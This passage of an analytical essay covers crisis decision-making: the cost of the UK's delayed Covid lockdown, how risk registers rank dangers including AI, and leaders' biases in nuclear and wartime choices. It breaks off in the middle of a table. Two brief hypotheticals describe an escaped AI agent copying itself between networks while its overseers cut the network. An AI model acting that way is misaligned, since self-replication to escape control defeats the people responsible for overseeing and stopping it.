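At a doubling time of 3.5 days, the middle of SAGE's estimate for 23 March, a week's delay means four times as many infections. The rest of SAGE's range gives the following increases:

| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Every 3.5 days | Every 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
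| 7 days | 5.0 times | 4 times | 3.4 times |
| 14 days | 25 times | 16 times | 11 times |
| 21 days | 128 times | 64 times | 38 times |

The same formula shows why official counts are misleading early in an epidemic. If infections double every 3.5 days and ten days pass between an infection and a positive test, infections grow about sevenfold over that delay. A count of 39 cases would then mean around 280 infections, even if the laboratories had missed nobody. Hospitals can look quiet for the same reason, since an intensive care unit ten days from full has used only about a seventh of the beds it can spare.

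The formula does not apply to the whole of the lost month. In February travellers were still bringing the virus into the country, and there was no steady growth rate to project. At that stage the UK mostly lost time to prepare, including time to expand testing, which would have detected the spread sooner.

### What an earlier lockdown might have saved

The Inquiry concludes that deaths in England up to 1 July would have been 48% lower, or about 23,000 fewer, if the lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March. The executive summary reprinted by East Devon Watch says that modelling "has established" this, but Hallett writes more cautiously in her own statement that "the evidence suggests" it.

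The figure closely matches one in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), by a team at Imperial College London. Their model divides the population by age and region, treats care homes separately, and tracks how many people are susceptible, infected, in hospital, recovered or dead. The researchers let the transmission rate change around the dates when policy changed, and looked for the rates that best reproduced records such as hospital admissions and deaths. They then reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier. Simulated deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% credible interval from 15,900 to 38,400. An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to about 33,000 lives, and this range doesn't allow for the possibility that the model itself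 is wrong.

The estimated 48% reduction in deaths is smaller than one would expect, since a quarter as many infections at the start of the lockdown should mean roughly 75% fewer deaths. A 48% reduction would fit infections slightly less than doubling during the week. The most likely explanation is that people were already keeping apart, partly on the government's advice of 16 March, so the epidemic was slowing before the lockdown began.

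Critics of the lockdown take this point further. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections were probably falling before 23 March. If he is right, the legal order to stay at home achieved less than the Imperial model assumes. This is difficult to settle because the time from infection to death varies by weeks, which blurs the date of the peak. But if voluntary measures turned the epidemic around, starting them a week earlier would also have saved many lives, so Wood's result is not an argument for delay.

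The rerun also assumes that people would have obeyed an earlier lockdown just as well. By 23 March they had watched Italy's hospitals fill up, and almost 300 people had died in the UK, more than 100 of them in the previous two days. A week earlier the order might have seemed excessive. Some of the deaths avoided by July might have happened later in the year instead, because fewer people would have had any immunity, although people whose infections were delayed until vaccines arrived would often have survived. The figure also leaves out the harm the lockdown did, for example to schooling and other medical care. An earlier start would have added to that harm unless it allowed an earlier end.

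UnHerd (2024) described the Inquiry's first report as a "wholesale attack on the lockdown approach itself". The second report rejects the view that locking down was wrong in principle, and argues that by 23 March the governments had no other choice. But it also finds that lighter restrictions before 16 March might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary. This finding is more useful than the estimate that locking down on 16 March would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England, because a lockdown that day would have required ministers to make an unprecedented decision within three days of SAGE's revised estimate. To impose light restrictions in early March, they would have had to act on weaker evidence, but the measures would have been less disruptive.

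### How risk registers choose dangers

Governments decide which dangers to plan for long before a specialist warns them of a specific threat. Many keep a risk register, a list of possible emergencies that officials rank by likelihood and potential harm. Departments then write plans, buy supplies and hold exercises for the dangers near the top. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. In one sense the register worked, because it correctly ranked a pandemic as a leading danger. But planners prepared for an influenza pandemic, and Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus.

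The National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the UK's public risk register, reportedly leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues base this on sources from 2018 and 2021, so the rules may have changed. They also report that the register classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure on the country, rather than an acute one that could become an emergency in days. As a result, they argue, the only official exercise that could currently prepare the UK for a sudden AI crisis is the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests whether the government could respond to emergencies in general.

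The two-year limit is probably the more damaging for advanced AI. If a country needs three years to train staff, pass a law and build secure facilities, a danger that enters the assessment two years ahead will arrive a year before the country is ready. AI abilities also grow so quickly that officials will find it hard to say what systems will be able to do even two years ahead. The likelihood limit matters less than it appears to, because some forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe far above once in 100,000 years, and an official who accepted them would have to include it. But unlike floods and influenza, AI catastrophes have no past record from which to calculate a frequency, and a department may omit the risk rather than defend a guess about its likelihood.

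There is still a good case for ranking risks by likelihood. Take a flood with a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage, and a rarer catastrophe with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing £1 trillion. The flood's expected cost is £200 million a year and the catastrophe's is £10 million, yet a ranking by severity alone would put the catastrophe first in the budget. Officials who assign likelihoods also have to state a judgement that others can challenge, which gives some protection against planning for whatever was in the news last. Mengesha and colleagues, who favour planning without likelihoods, concede that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden weighting. When American planners drew up 15 national scenarios in the 2000s, 12 of them concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities the government should have was also weighted towards terrorism.

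Assessors can misjudge novel risks when they reduce a wide disagreement to one number. Suppose officials are 90% confident that the trillion-pound catastrophe has a 1-in-100,000 annual chance, but think there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and the annual chance is 1 in 100. The expected cost is then about £1 billion a year, five times that of the flood. An assessor who records only the more probable estimate will rank the catastrophe far below the flood, and will leave it off the list if the cut-off is just above that estimate.

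## Whether leaders judge badly under pressure

A leader who receives a good warning in time can still make a bad decision. Some bad decisions are errors, in which the leader misreads the evidence, overlooks an option, or picks one that serves their own aims less well than another would. Others make sense from the leader's point of view. For example, a president who is losing a war may escalate because only a victory would keep them in office, which is known as gambling for resurrection. Better briefings can correct errors, but they won't change a leader's aims.

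To show that a leader judged badly, one has to show that they would have chosen differently after seeing the same facts clearly. A bad outcome does not prove this. In the earlier example of the escaped AI agent, the team was right to cut the network even though most of its alarms were false. Historians can rarely show what a leader would have chosen, so much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change a detail that should not matter and see whether people's choices change.

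### How threat may distort judgement

In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations under threat. They argued that people under threat take in less information, attend mainly to whatever looks most urgent, and fall back on what they have practised most, while authority moves to a few people at the top. Practised routines are fast and work well if the danger resembles earlier ones, but they fail when it is new. For example, officials might treat an AI agent that is copying itself between networks as an ordinary break-in and spend the first day looking for a human hacker.

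Irving Janis focused more on how advisers treat each other. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he described close-knit teams whose members stop raising objections, treat silence as agreement and shield the leader from outside criticism. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of CIA-trained exiles in Cuba in April 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had opposed the plan in private and later blamed himself for keeping quiet in the meetings. But Janis picked his cases knowing how they had ended, and later laboratory studies gave only mixed support to the claim that close-knit groups make worse decisions. Hostility can also silence people, as it did in Downing Street in 2020.

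Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts that people will take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Their best-known test concerns a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain programme. When the researchers describe the same programmes by deaths, as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, most people choose the gamble.

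The theory explains this with a value function that flattens as the numbers grow. Suppose that *x* lives have a felt value of $x^{0.88}$, using the exponent that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 for money. Leaving aside how people distort probabilities, which the full theory also covers, the two versions compare as follows:

$$\text{Lives saved: } 200^{0.88} \approx 106 \;>\; \tfrac{1}{3} \times 600^{0.88} \approx 93$$

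$$\text{Deaths: } 400^{0.88} \approx 195 \;>\; \tfrac{2}{3} \times 600^{0.88} \approx 186$$

The certain gain feels better than the gamble, and the certain loss feels worse.

It is hard to know what real leaders count as a loss. In April 1980 Jimmy Carter ordered a risky mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and it failed. The political scientist Rose McDermott has argued that Carter saw himself as already losing, which made the risk attractive. But he also faced re-election that November, so the gamble could have served his own interests.

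The flattening curve may also explain why very large death tolls move people so little. With the same exponent, two million deaths weigh about 14 times as much as 100,000, rather than 20 times. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing, and argues that concern can even fall as the numbers rise. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a 2017 survey experiment in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 US troops. About 56% approved if the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% if it would kill two million. Numbing could explain why the difference was so small. But some respondents may put American soldiers ahead of any number of foreign civilians, which is a moral position rather than an error in reasoning.

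### Politicians and citizens on the same tasks

Most research on these effects uses students or the general public. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, instead gave four decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens in the same countries.

- **Framing.** This was the disease problem, which 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens answered.
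- **Sunk costs.** A $500 million loan programme has returned $50 million or $200 million less than planned, and officials ask for another $100 million to extend it. The task went to 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens.
- **Status quo.** Respondents choose between an economic plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and one with 5% of each. Some read that the first plan is current policy, and others that the second is. The sample was 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens.
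- **Time discounting.** A community centre can have $10 million within six months or a larger sum in two years. The analysis covers 211 politicians and 1,538 citizens.

The study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble, lives-saved wording | 41% (32–52) | 36% (33–39) |
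| Chose the gamble, deaths wording | 80% (69–88) | 71% (67–74) |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% (80–87) | 71% (70–72) |
| Chose the plan labelled as current policy | 67% (63–72) | 64% (63–66) |
| Average sum needed to wait two years | $14.3m (13.9–14.7) | $14.6m (14.4–14.8) |

Holding office evidently does not protect people from being swayed by how a choice is presented. The wording of the disease problem shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. In the status quo task, labeling a plan as current policy had a similar effect. Among politicians, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was labeled current policy, but only 34% did when the 5% plan was. Among citizens, the shares were 68% and 40%.

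Sheffer and his co-authors also say that politicians are more prone than citizens to escalate after a loss and to stick with the status quo. The evidence on the status quo is weak, since the overall gap is three points and the intervals overlap. The evidence on escalation is much clearer, with a gap of 13 points in the sunk-cost task. Politicians' liking for public spending doesn't explain that gap, because even those who opposed government intervention in the economy voted to extend the programme in the task 81% of the time.

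But a vote to extend the programme could have been reasonable. The officials in the story predicted that the extension would return the new $100 million and recover everything the programme had lost, so anyone who believed them should have voted yes. If past losses had swayed politicians, support would probably have been higher after the larger loss, especially as the promised recovery was larger too. Instead, 81% of politicians supported the extension after a $200 million loss and 86% after a $50 million loss, a difference within the margin of error. Politicians may have trusted the officials' forecast more than citizens did. If that is a weakness, it is a different one from being swayed by past losses.

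In the time task, both groups were impatient. Waiting an extra year and a half for $14.3 million instead of $10 million is a return of about 27% a year. At that rate, avoiding $100 of damage ten years from now is worth about $9 today, compared with $68 at the 4% rate used earlier for flood defences. Their true rate is probably lower than 27%, because the sums on offer rose in large steps. Politicians were more consistent than citizens. About 30% of politicians and half of citizens gave inconsistent answers, which the researchers set aside.

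None of the tasks put anyone under much pressure, since the stakes were hypothetical. Some politicians read a scenario in which an election was a month away and reporters wanted to know their position, but this mild pressure made no reliable difference to their votes on the loan programme. The samples were also uneven. Conservatives held 54% of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up less than a third of the Canadian politicians who took part in either round. The study is good evidence that politicians in office have ordinary biases, but it cannot show whether a crisis makes those biases worse.

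### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Hamburg institute IFSH, tried to recreate the pressure in virtual reality. In their simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, the participant plays a president who has 15 minutes to decide whether to launch on warning. It is named after the card of codes that US presidents carry. Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals based in Washington, according to Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security.

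Borger (2021), in *15 minutes to save the world*, describes sitting behind the president's desk with his options on three sheets of paper. The most moderate option would kill at least five million people, and the most comprehensive up to 45 million. He found it hard to focus on the details because people were shouting at him through an earpiece and from the screens.

Most participants launched, though reports differ on how many. One figure is 90% of 79 participants. But Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to an interview with Weiner, says that two-thirds launched, often escalating the conflict, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. The reports may count different groups. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, with release set for December 2025, so other researchers can check the count.

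*Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner 2024) casts doubt on whether any US president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. Weiner's explanation, as Riles reports it, is that people in a crisis revert to learned language and institutional habits, and try to protect military assets before human lives. This is close to the explanation given by Staw, Sandelands and Dutton.

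A high launch rate doesn't by itself show that leaders judge badly under pressure. Showing that time pressure caused the launches would require comparing these participants with people who had unlimited time. Sagan and Valentino's respondents faced no time limit and no incoming missiles, and about half still approved of a nuclear strike. Some of those who launched may also have done so because they thought US policy called for a president to launch. That would be a reason to question the policy, but it isn't evidence that they reasoned badly.

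Students and policy staff are imperfect substitutes for a president. A volunteer in a headset knows that nobody will die, and may launch because a game seems to call for action. A president would have familiar advisers and would know whether relations with the supposed attacker had been getting worse, which matters a great deal in judging whether an alarm is real. Policy staff are probably a better guide than students, since people like them write the briefings. A president still might not do better than either group, because real fear could be far more disruptive than the stress of a simulation.

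### How the list of options changes the choice

The options advisers list also matter. Scientific American reports a survey experiment in which Weiner gave some people a list of strikes alone and others a list that also included "don't launch". More people declined to launch when that option was listed. The difference came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

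This is better evidence of error than the launch rate in the simulation. People who preferred not to launch could have refused every strike on the list, but apparently that did not occur to them. They may also have taken the extra option as a sign that refusing was respectable. Weiner wants every real briefing to present that option as prominently as the strikes. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, would add "pause and verify" to the same page. Either change would be easy to make and would leave the president free to launch.

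Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tested whether a worse option can make a terrible one look acceptable. They gave 2,957 American adults a version of Sagan and Valentino's scenario, a ground war with Iran that the United States would win either way. Half chose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. For the other half, the strike would kill two million. The expected number of US troop deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention troop deaths. Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time with both strikes and the ground war as options.

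According to Scientific American, people who had first rejected a strike often switched to the one that would kill 100,000. Respondents who had seen only the strike that would kill two million could consistently reject it and then accept the smaller one, which was a new option. But those who had already rejected the smaller strike made an error when they accepted it because a worse one appeared beside it. Shops exploit the same weakness when they display an overpriced item to make another look like a bargain.

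Support for a strike also rose with the number of troops it would save, which is not irrational in itself. But people were less willing to use the bomb to cut troop deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero, even though both strikes would save 8,000 troops. The flattening curve predicts this difference, though respondents might also have doubted the point of a nuclear strike that still left 12,000 Americans to die.

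In earlier studies, people who favoured harsh domestic policies such as the death penalty were much more likely to support a nuclear strike. Slovic and his co-authors also worry that a leader's punitive disposition might drive the decision in place of careful analysis. In their sample, though, 68% of Republicans and only 8% of Democrats scored high on punitiveness, so it is hard to separate from party. A belief in retribution is also a value, and better information would not necessarily change it.

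Research on this subject is still thin. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 suitable empirical articles published since the Cold War, but only limited progress from scattered, one-off studies towards a coordinated field.

Presidents have also shown more restraint than survey respondents. About 36,000 American service members died in the Korean War and 58,000 in the Vietnam War, far more than the 20,000 in Sagan and Valentino's scenario, yet no president used a nuclear weapon in either war. The comparison is suggestive at best, because those presidents had to worry about Soviet retaliation, which the Iranian scenario leaves out.

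### Experience and careful procedure

In *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (2013), Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor question how far findings from experiments on students apply to leaders. They argue that experienced people often reason better in their own field, for instance by thinking further ahead about how an opponent will respond. But experience can also make people overconfident. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), McDermott expects four biases to affect nuclear decisions, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, in which people trust a judgement too much because the evidence seems to fit together.

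People learn most from experience when similar decisions recur and they soon find out whether they were right. Presidents get plenty of this practice in bargaining with rivals and judging what an opponent will accept, but none in responding to a nuclear attack. Their experience is therefore a better reason to trust them in a slow confrontation than during a missile alert.

A careful procedure might make up for some of these weaknesses. In *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987), Herek, Janis and Huth examined 19 crises that the United States faced after the Second World War. They searched accounts of each crisis for seven faults in how officials made decisions, such as considering too few options, ignoring the risks of the preferred one, or making no plan in case it failed. The more faults they found in a crisis, the worse experts tended to rate its outcome, both for American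 interests and for the level of international conflict.

David Welch disputed this in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989). The original study had rated the handling of the Cuban missile crisis highly, but Welch used newer evidence to argue that it had several of the faults. If a flawed procedure could lead to such a good outcome, the link between procedure and outcome was weaker than it looked. Herek, Janis and Huth replied that Welch had made major errors of his own.

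Their disagreement shows how hard it is to measure the quality of procedure after a crisis. Historians who know that a crisis ended peacefully may describe its meetings as better than they were. A short deadline could also cause both poor procedure and a bad outcome, in which case better meetings would help less than the correlation implies. Nineteen crises are too few to separate these explanations.

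The Cuban missile crisis is still the usual example of deliberation that worked. Janis contrasted it with the Bay of Pigs because many of the same people took part in both decisions. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962 and kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. He stayed away from some of the meetings so that they would speak more freely. At first Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike, but he eventually chose a naval blockade, which he could tighten or lift as events developed.

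On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Kennedy held back the retaliation his advisers had planned for such a case. That evening his brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the next day the Soviet Union announced that it would withdraw its own from Cuba. Kennedy's group did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons that might have been used against an American invasion. The blockade avoided a danger they had not properly weighed, so the good outcome was partly due to luck.

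Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, cites the same crisis as a case in which misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear-armed states close to catastrophe. The two accounts are compatible, since bad assumptions helped cause the crisis before careful argument helped end it. But that argument took days. Kennedy's advisers first favored bombing, and if he had been given only half an hour, he would probably have had to act on that advice.

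### Slovic and McDermott on a president at war

Slovic and McDermott (2026), two of the researchers behind the Iran survey, wrote *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape' in Iran* in May, during the US war with Iran. They argue that President Donald Trump shows many of the psychological traits that may lead to unwise and indefensible nuclear use. They want the war to alert military and civilian leaders to that danger.

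This is an argument about risk, not a diagnosis. Public behaviour is a poor basis for conclusions about a person's mind, and the American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to give professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. The survey results give some grounds for concern about a president at war, since support for a nuclear strike rose with expected American losses. But they describe how groups of respondents answered a questionnaire, and cannot predict what any one president will do.

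McDermott argues that authoritarian leaders are freer to act on their biases because institutions and public opinion constrain them less. An American president has much of the same freedom in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, because the president alone has the authority to order their use. If any president could misjudge that decision, a check on it is useful even if the claims about Trump are wrong, provided that it doesn't prevent a justified response.

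A "nuclear escape", in which a president uses a nuclear weapon to get out of a failing war, is not necessarily an error of judgment. The president might have misjudged the consequences, or might have seen them clearly and cared more about staying in power.

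## When a gamble serves the leader and harms the country

Suppose a president is losing a war shortly before an election. She can accept a settlement that costs the country 5 units, counting lives, money and territory together, and voters will then give her a 5% chance of keeping office. Or she can order a last offensive, with a 20% chance of gaining the country 10 and an 80% chance of losing it 30. Voters will keep her if the offensive succeeds and remove her if it fails. For the country, the expected result of attacking is

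$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 30 = -22,$$

which is 17 worse than settling. But the president's chance of survival rises from 5% to 20%. If she cares only about office, she should attack.

She can gamble because she has little to lose. A failed offensive leaves the country 25 worse off than the settlement would, but she loses only the 5% chance she had. If defeat set the country back 300 instead of 30, the expected result would fall to −238, but she would still attack.

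### What would remove the conflict

Each change below is enough to remove the conflict if the other numbers stay the same.

| What changes | In the example | Conflict disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Her chance of keeping office after settling | 5% | above 20% |
| Her chance of keeping office after a victory | 100% | below 25% |
| The country's gain from victory | 10 | above 95 |
| The country's loss from defeat | 30 | below 8.75 |
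| The chance of victory | 20% | below 5% or above 62.5% |

The first two changes give her a reason to settle. A larger gain or smaller loss makes the offensive worthwhile for the country too. The last row shows that she will attack against the country's interests at any chance of victory between 5% and 62.5%.

She might also settle because she cares about the country. If she gives its losses full weight, she will attack only if office is worth more than about 113 units to her, nearly four times the loss from outright defeat.

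Threatening to punish the leader can discourage her from attacking or encourage her to, depending on when the punishment applies. If she faces prison only after a failed offensive, she will settle as long as prison is at least a fifth as bad for her as office is good. But if she faces prison whenever she loses office, the threat makes attacking more attractive, because attacking cuts her chance of prison from 95% to 80%.

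### Why voters punish defeat

Voters could remove this conflict of interest by forgiving leaders who settle, but forgiveness can also encourage wars, as Downs and Rocke (1994) explain in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. A head of state knows far more than voters do about whether a foreign war is worth fighting. Some leaders in their model are also more adventurous than others, and voters cannot tell which kind they have elected, so they judge by the outcome. If voters forgave every defeat, an adventurous leader would risk little by starting a war. Removing leaders who lose discourages such wars, but it also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to fight on.

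Gambling for resurrection can therefore be a side effect of a sensible rule. Voters face a similar problem when they cannot tell useful flood defences from waste.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even when everyone has the same information. Their leader needs the support of a majority of *n* people, who might be voters, generals or party officials. If the war ends at *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher is better for the country, each of them backs the leader with probability *s(x)*. The leader's chance of survival is

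$$u(x) = \Pr[V \geq n/2],$$

where *V* is the number of backers and follows a binomial distribution.

With 51 supporters and *s(x)* = *x*, a leader whose war is heading for an outcome of 0.4 has about a 7% chance of survival. A gamble that is equally likely to end at 0.3 or 0.5 leaves the average outcome unchanged but raises that chance to about 25%. If the war is heading for 0.6, the leader's chance is about 93%, and an equal gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 would cut it to 75%. The same leader would therefore gamble at 0.4 but not at 0.6.

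Prospect theory also predicts that leaders who are losing will take risks. It differs most clearly from Goemans and Fey's model for a leader who is losing a war but cannot lose office, such as a president in a final term with a loyal legislature. In that model, the leader has no reason to gamble, but prospect theory still predicts risk-taking.

Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision in early 1917 to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. They argue that Germany's political leaders so badly needed a peace their supporters would accept that they went ahead knowing the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were, but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. The United States declared war in April 1917, and the Kaiser lost his throne in November 1918. Overconfidence may explain part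 of the decision, because the German naval staff had predicted that Britain would give in within about five months.

### What happens to leaders who lose

The worked example assumes that an elected leader's survival depends almost entirely on the war, but research on leaders' fates suggests that this is exaggerated. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Debs and Goemans found that a war's outcome affects democratic leaders' hold on office less than it affects other leaders', and that democratic leaders fare relatively well after leaving office. Winston Churchill lost the 1945 election weeks after victory in Europe, and George H. W. Bush lost in 1992 after winning the Gulf War.

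More moderate numbers can reverse the president's choice. Suppose voters would keep her in office 50% of the time after a victory, 20% after a settlement and 10% after a failed offensive. Attacking then gives her an 18% chance of staying in office, slightly less than the 20% from settling.

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that leaders of partly repressive regimes are the most tempted to gamble. A dictator can often suppress his opponents after a moderate defeat, and an elected leader who loses office can usually return to private life. The leader of a regime in between may face exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat, so a disastrous one would leave him little worse off. Goemans put Germany's wartime leadership in this group, so the submarine campaign is a weak guide to what an elected government would do.

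Democracies can also get out of a losing war by electing a new leader. Croco found in *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) that domestic audiences punish leaders for defeat mainly when those leaders were responsible for the country's involvement in the war. A successor who had no part in that decision can settle with less political risk. Dwight Eisenhower, for example, took office in January 1953 and accepted an armistice in Korea that July. But the next election may be years away, too late to stop an incumbent from gambling on a nuclear strike.

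### Starting a war to stay in office

In a diversionary war, a leader starts or escalates a foreign conflict to distract from trouble at home or to rally support. The usual example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982, when the military government faced a failing economy and street protests. Crowds cheered the invasion, but Argentina lost the war in June and its president, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days.

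Even Margaret Thatcher, who won the Falklands War, may have gained little from it, although many people credited the war for her Conservatives' large majority in 1983. In *Government Popularity and the Falklands War* (1987), Sanders, Ward and colleagues attributed most of her party's recovery to the economy and estimated that the war added about three points for only a few months. If victory wins so few votes, going to war is a poor electoral strategy, but a desperate leader might overestimate the benefit.

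Larger studies have found little evidence that elected leaders start wars to divert attention from problems at home. Joanne Gowa found in *Politics at the Water's Edge* (1998) that American use of force abroad did not vary with elections or the business cycle. Leeds and Davis found in *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (1997) that leaders of industrial democracies were not consistently more likely to start disputes when they were politically weak. Other researchers have found that presidents' domestic standing does affect their use of force, so the American evidence is mixed.

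In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, the opposite of what the theory of diversionary war predicts. In their later book, *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), they found that leaders who feared a coup or a revolt were more likely to start a conflict, since a war could help them survive, but those who feared only an ordinary removal, such as an election defeat, were not.

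American presidents have sometimes put off escalation until after an election. Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965, after winning the 1964 election as the candidate of restraint. George H. W. Bush announced on 8 November 1990, two days after the midterms, that he would nearly double the American forces facing Iraq. Both presidents apparently thought escalation might lose votes.

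These null results have two limits. Foreign governments may avoid provoking a leader who looks eager for a fight, and a weak leader would then have fewer chances to start one. More importantly, most of these studies count new disputes, so they provide little evidence about whether leaders prolong wars to avoid admitting defeat. A leader might do that even if they would never start a war for votes.

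### How public threats bind a leader

Leaders can make it harder for themselves to back down by making a threat in public. The domestic political penalty for then backing down is known as audience costs. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that these costs make threats believable, and that elected leaders can create them more easily because voters can remove those leaders from office.

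Suppose two presidents are each in a dispute over an island. The first would lose 2 points in a war and the second would lose 20, but the adversary does not know which of them it faces. Either president could concede the island quietly and lose nothing, so neither would fight. Suppose also that a president who backs down after a public threat loses 5 points. The first president would then fight if she had threatened to, because she would lose less from war than from backing down. The second would still back down, so she has reason not to make the threat. An adversary who hears a threat should therefore take it more seriously.

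The same penalty can push a leader to gamble. A president who promises never to accept defeat lowers her chance of surviving a settlement (the first row of the table above). Fearon's argument depends on leaders being trapped this way, because an adversary would learn nothing from a threat that a leader could drop without penalty.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked in historical crises for audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for backing down from a threat, and found little evidence of them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they argue that leaders see the danger of committing themselves and usually keep their threats vague. Voters care more about whether a policy is wise than whether it matches an earlier speech, and they may punish a leader for damaging the country's reputation even if the leader made no threat. Snyder and Borghard add that authoritarian adversaries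 often fail to recognise audience costs, in which case a threat is no more convincing to them.

Barack Obama's warning to Syria fits part of this criticism. In August 2012 he said that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. After a sarin attack a year later, he asked Congress to authorise a strike, then accepted a deal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons. Many commentators criticised him for backing down, but polls showed that most Americans opposed a strike, so carrying out the threat could have hurt him more politically.

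Survey experiments do find a penalty. Tomz reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) that Americans disapproved more of a president who made an empty threat than of one who stayed out. Levendusky and Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that a president can reduce the penalty by explaining that new information justified backing down. These results are compatible with Snyder and Borghard's, because historical leaders could choose vague words and prepare excuses, while survey respondents judged scenarios the researchers wrote. The penalty is not limited to elected leaders. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, cite studies in which Russians and Chinese also disapproved of leaders who threatened force and then backed down.

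### Whether voters would restrain a nuclear strike

Voters could discourage a nuclear gamble if they punished a president for taking it, even when it worked. Sagan and Valentino's 2017 survey, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, suggests that many Americans would not. They modelled their scenario on Harry Truman's choice in 1945 between invading Japan and dropping the atomic bomb. Roughly half of respondents preferred the nuclear strike, but Scientific American reports that about 59% would support a president's decision to launch it, with either of the survey's two hypothetical death tolls. A president seeking re-election could therefore order the strike and still have the backing of some people who would not have chosen it.

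Slovic and colleagues repeated the survey's design in a 2020 study and linked support for a strike to conservative views on abortion, guns and immigration as well as the death penalty. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some presidents would meet the least resistance from the voters they most depend on. In the team's newer survey, some respondents still chose a strike when the scenario resembled the position of a president gambling for resurrection, with a long war, public opposition and political tensions but no mention of American troop deaths.

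Other surveys have found much less support, so it is unsafe to treat 59% as a fixed level of public approval. Smetana and colleagues cite work by Allison, Herzog and Ko, in which Americans, Japanese and South Koreans showed little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation. Koch and Wells found that vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast's aftermath reduced support. After a real strike, voters would see images of the aftermath and might turn against a president whose decision they had approved in a questionnaire. That would be too late to prevent the strike, but a president who expected this reaction might hold back.

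Public opinion can restrain anyone beforehand only if it influences the people making or advising on the decision. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Smetana and colleagues tested this with 103 British members of Parliament (MPs), as well as 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Each participant played the national security adviser to the president or prime minister.

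In the first scenario, Iran attacks American or British bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The president or prime minister has already threatened a nuclear response. The options are a limited nuclear strike, with a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, and a conventional strike, with a moderate chance and less collateral damage. The researchers told some participants that 81% of the public supported nuclear retaliation and others that 81% opposed it.

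| Response in the Iran scenario | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
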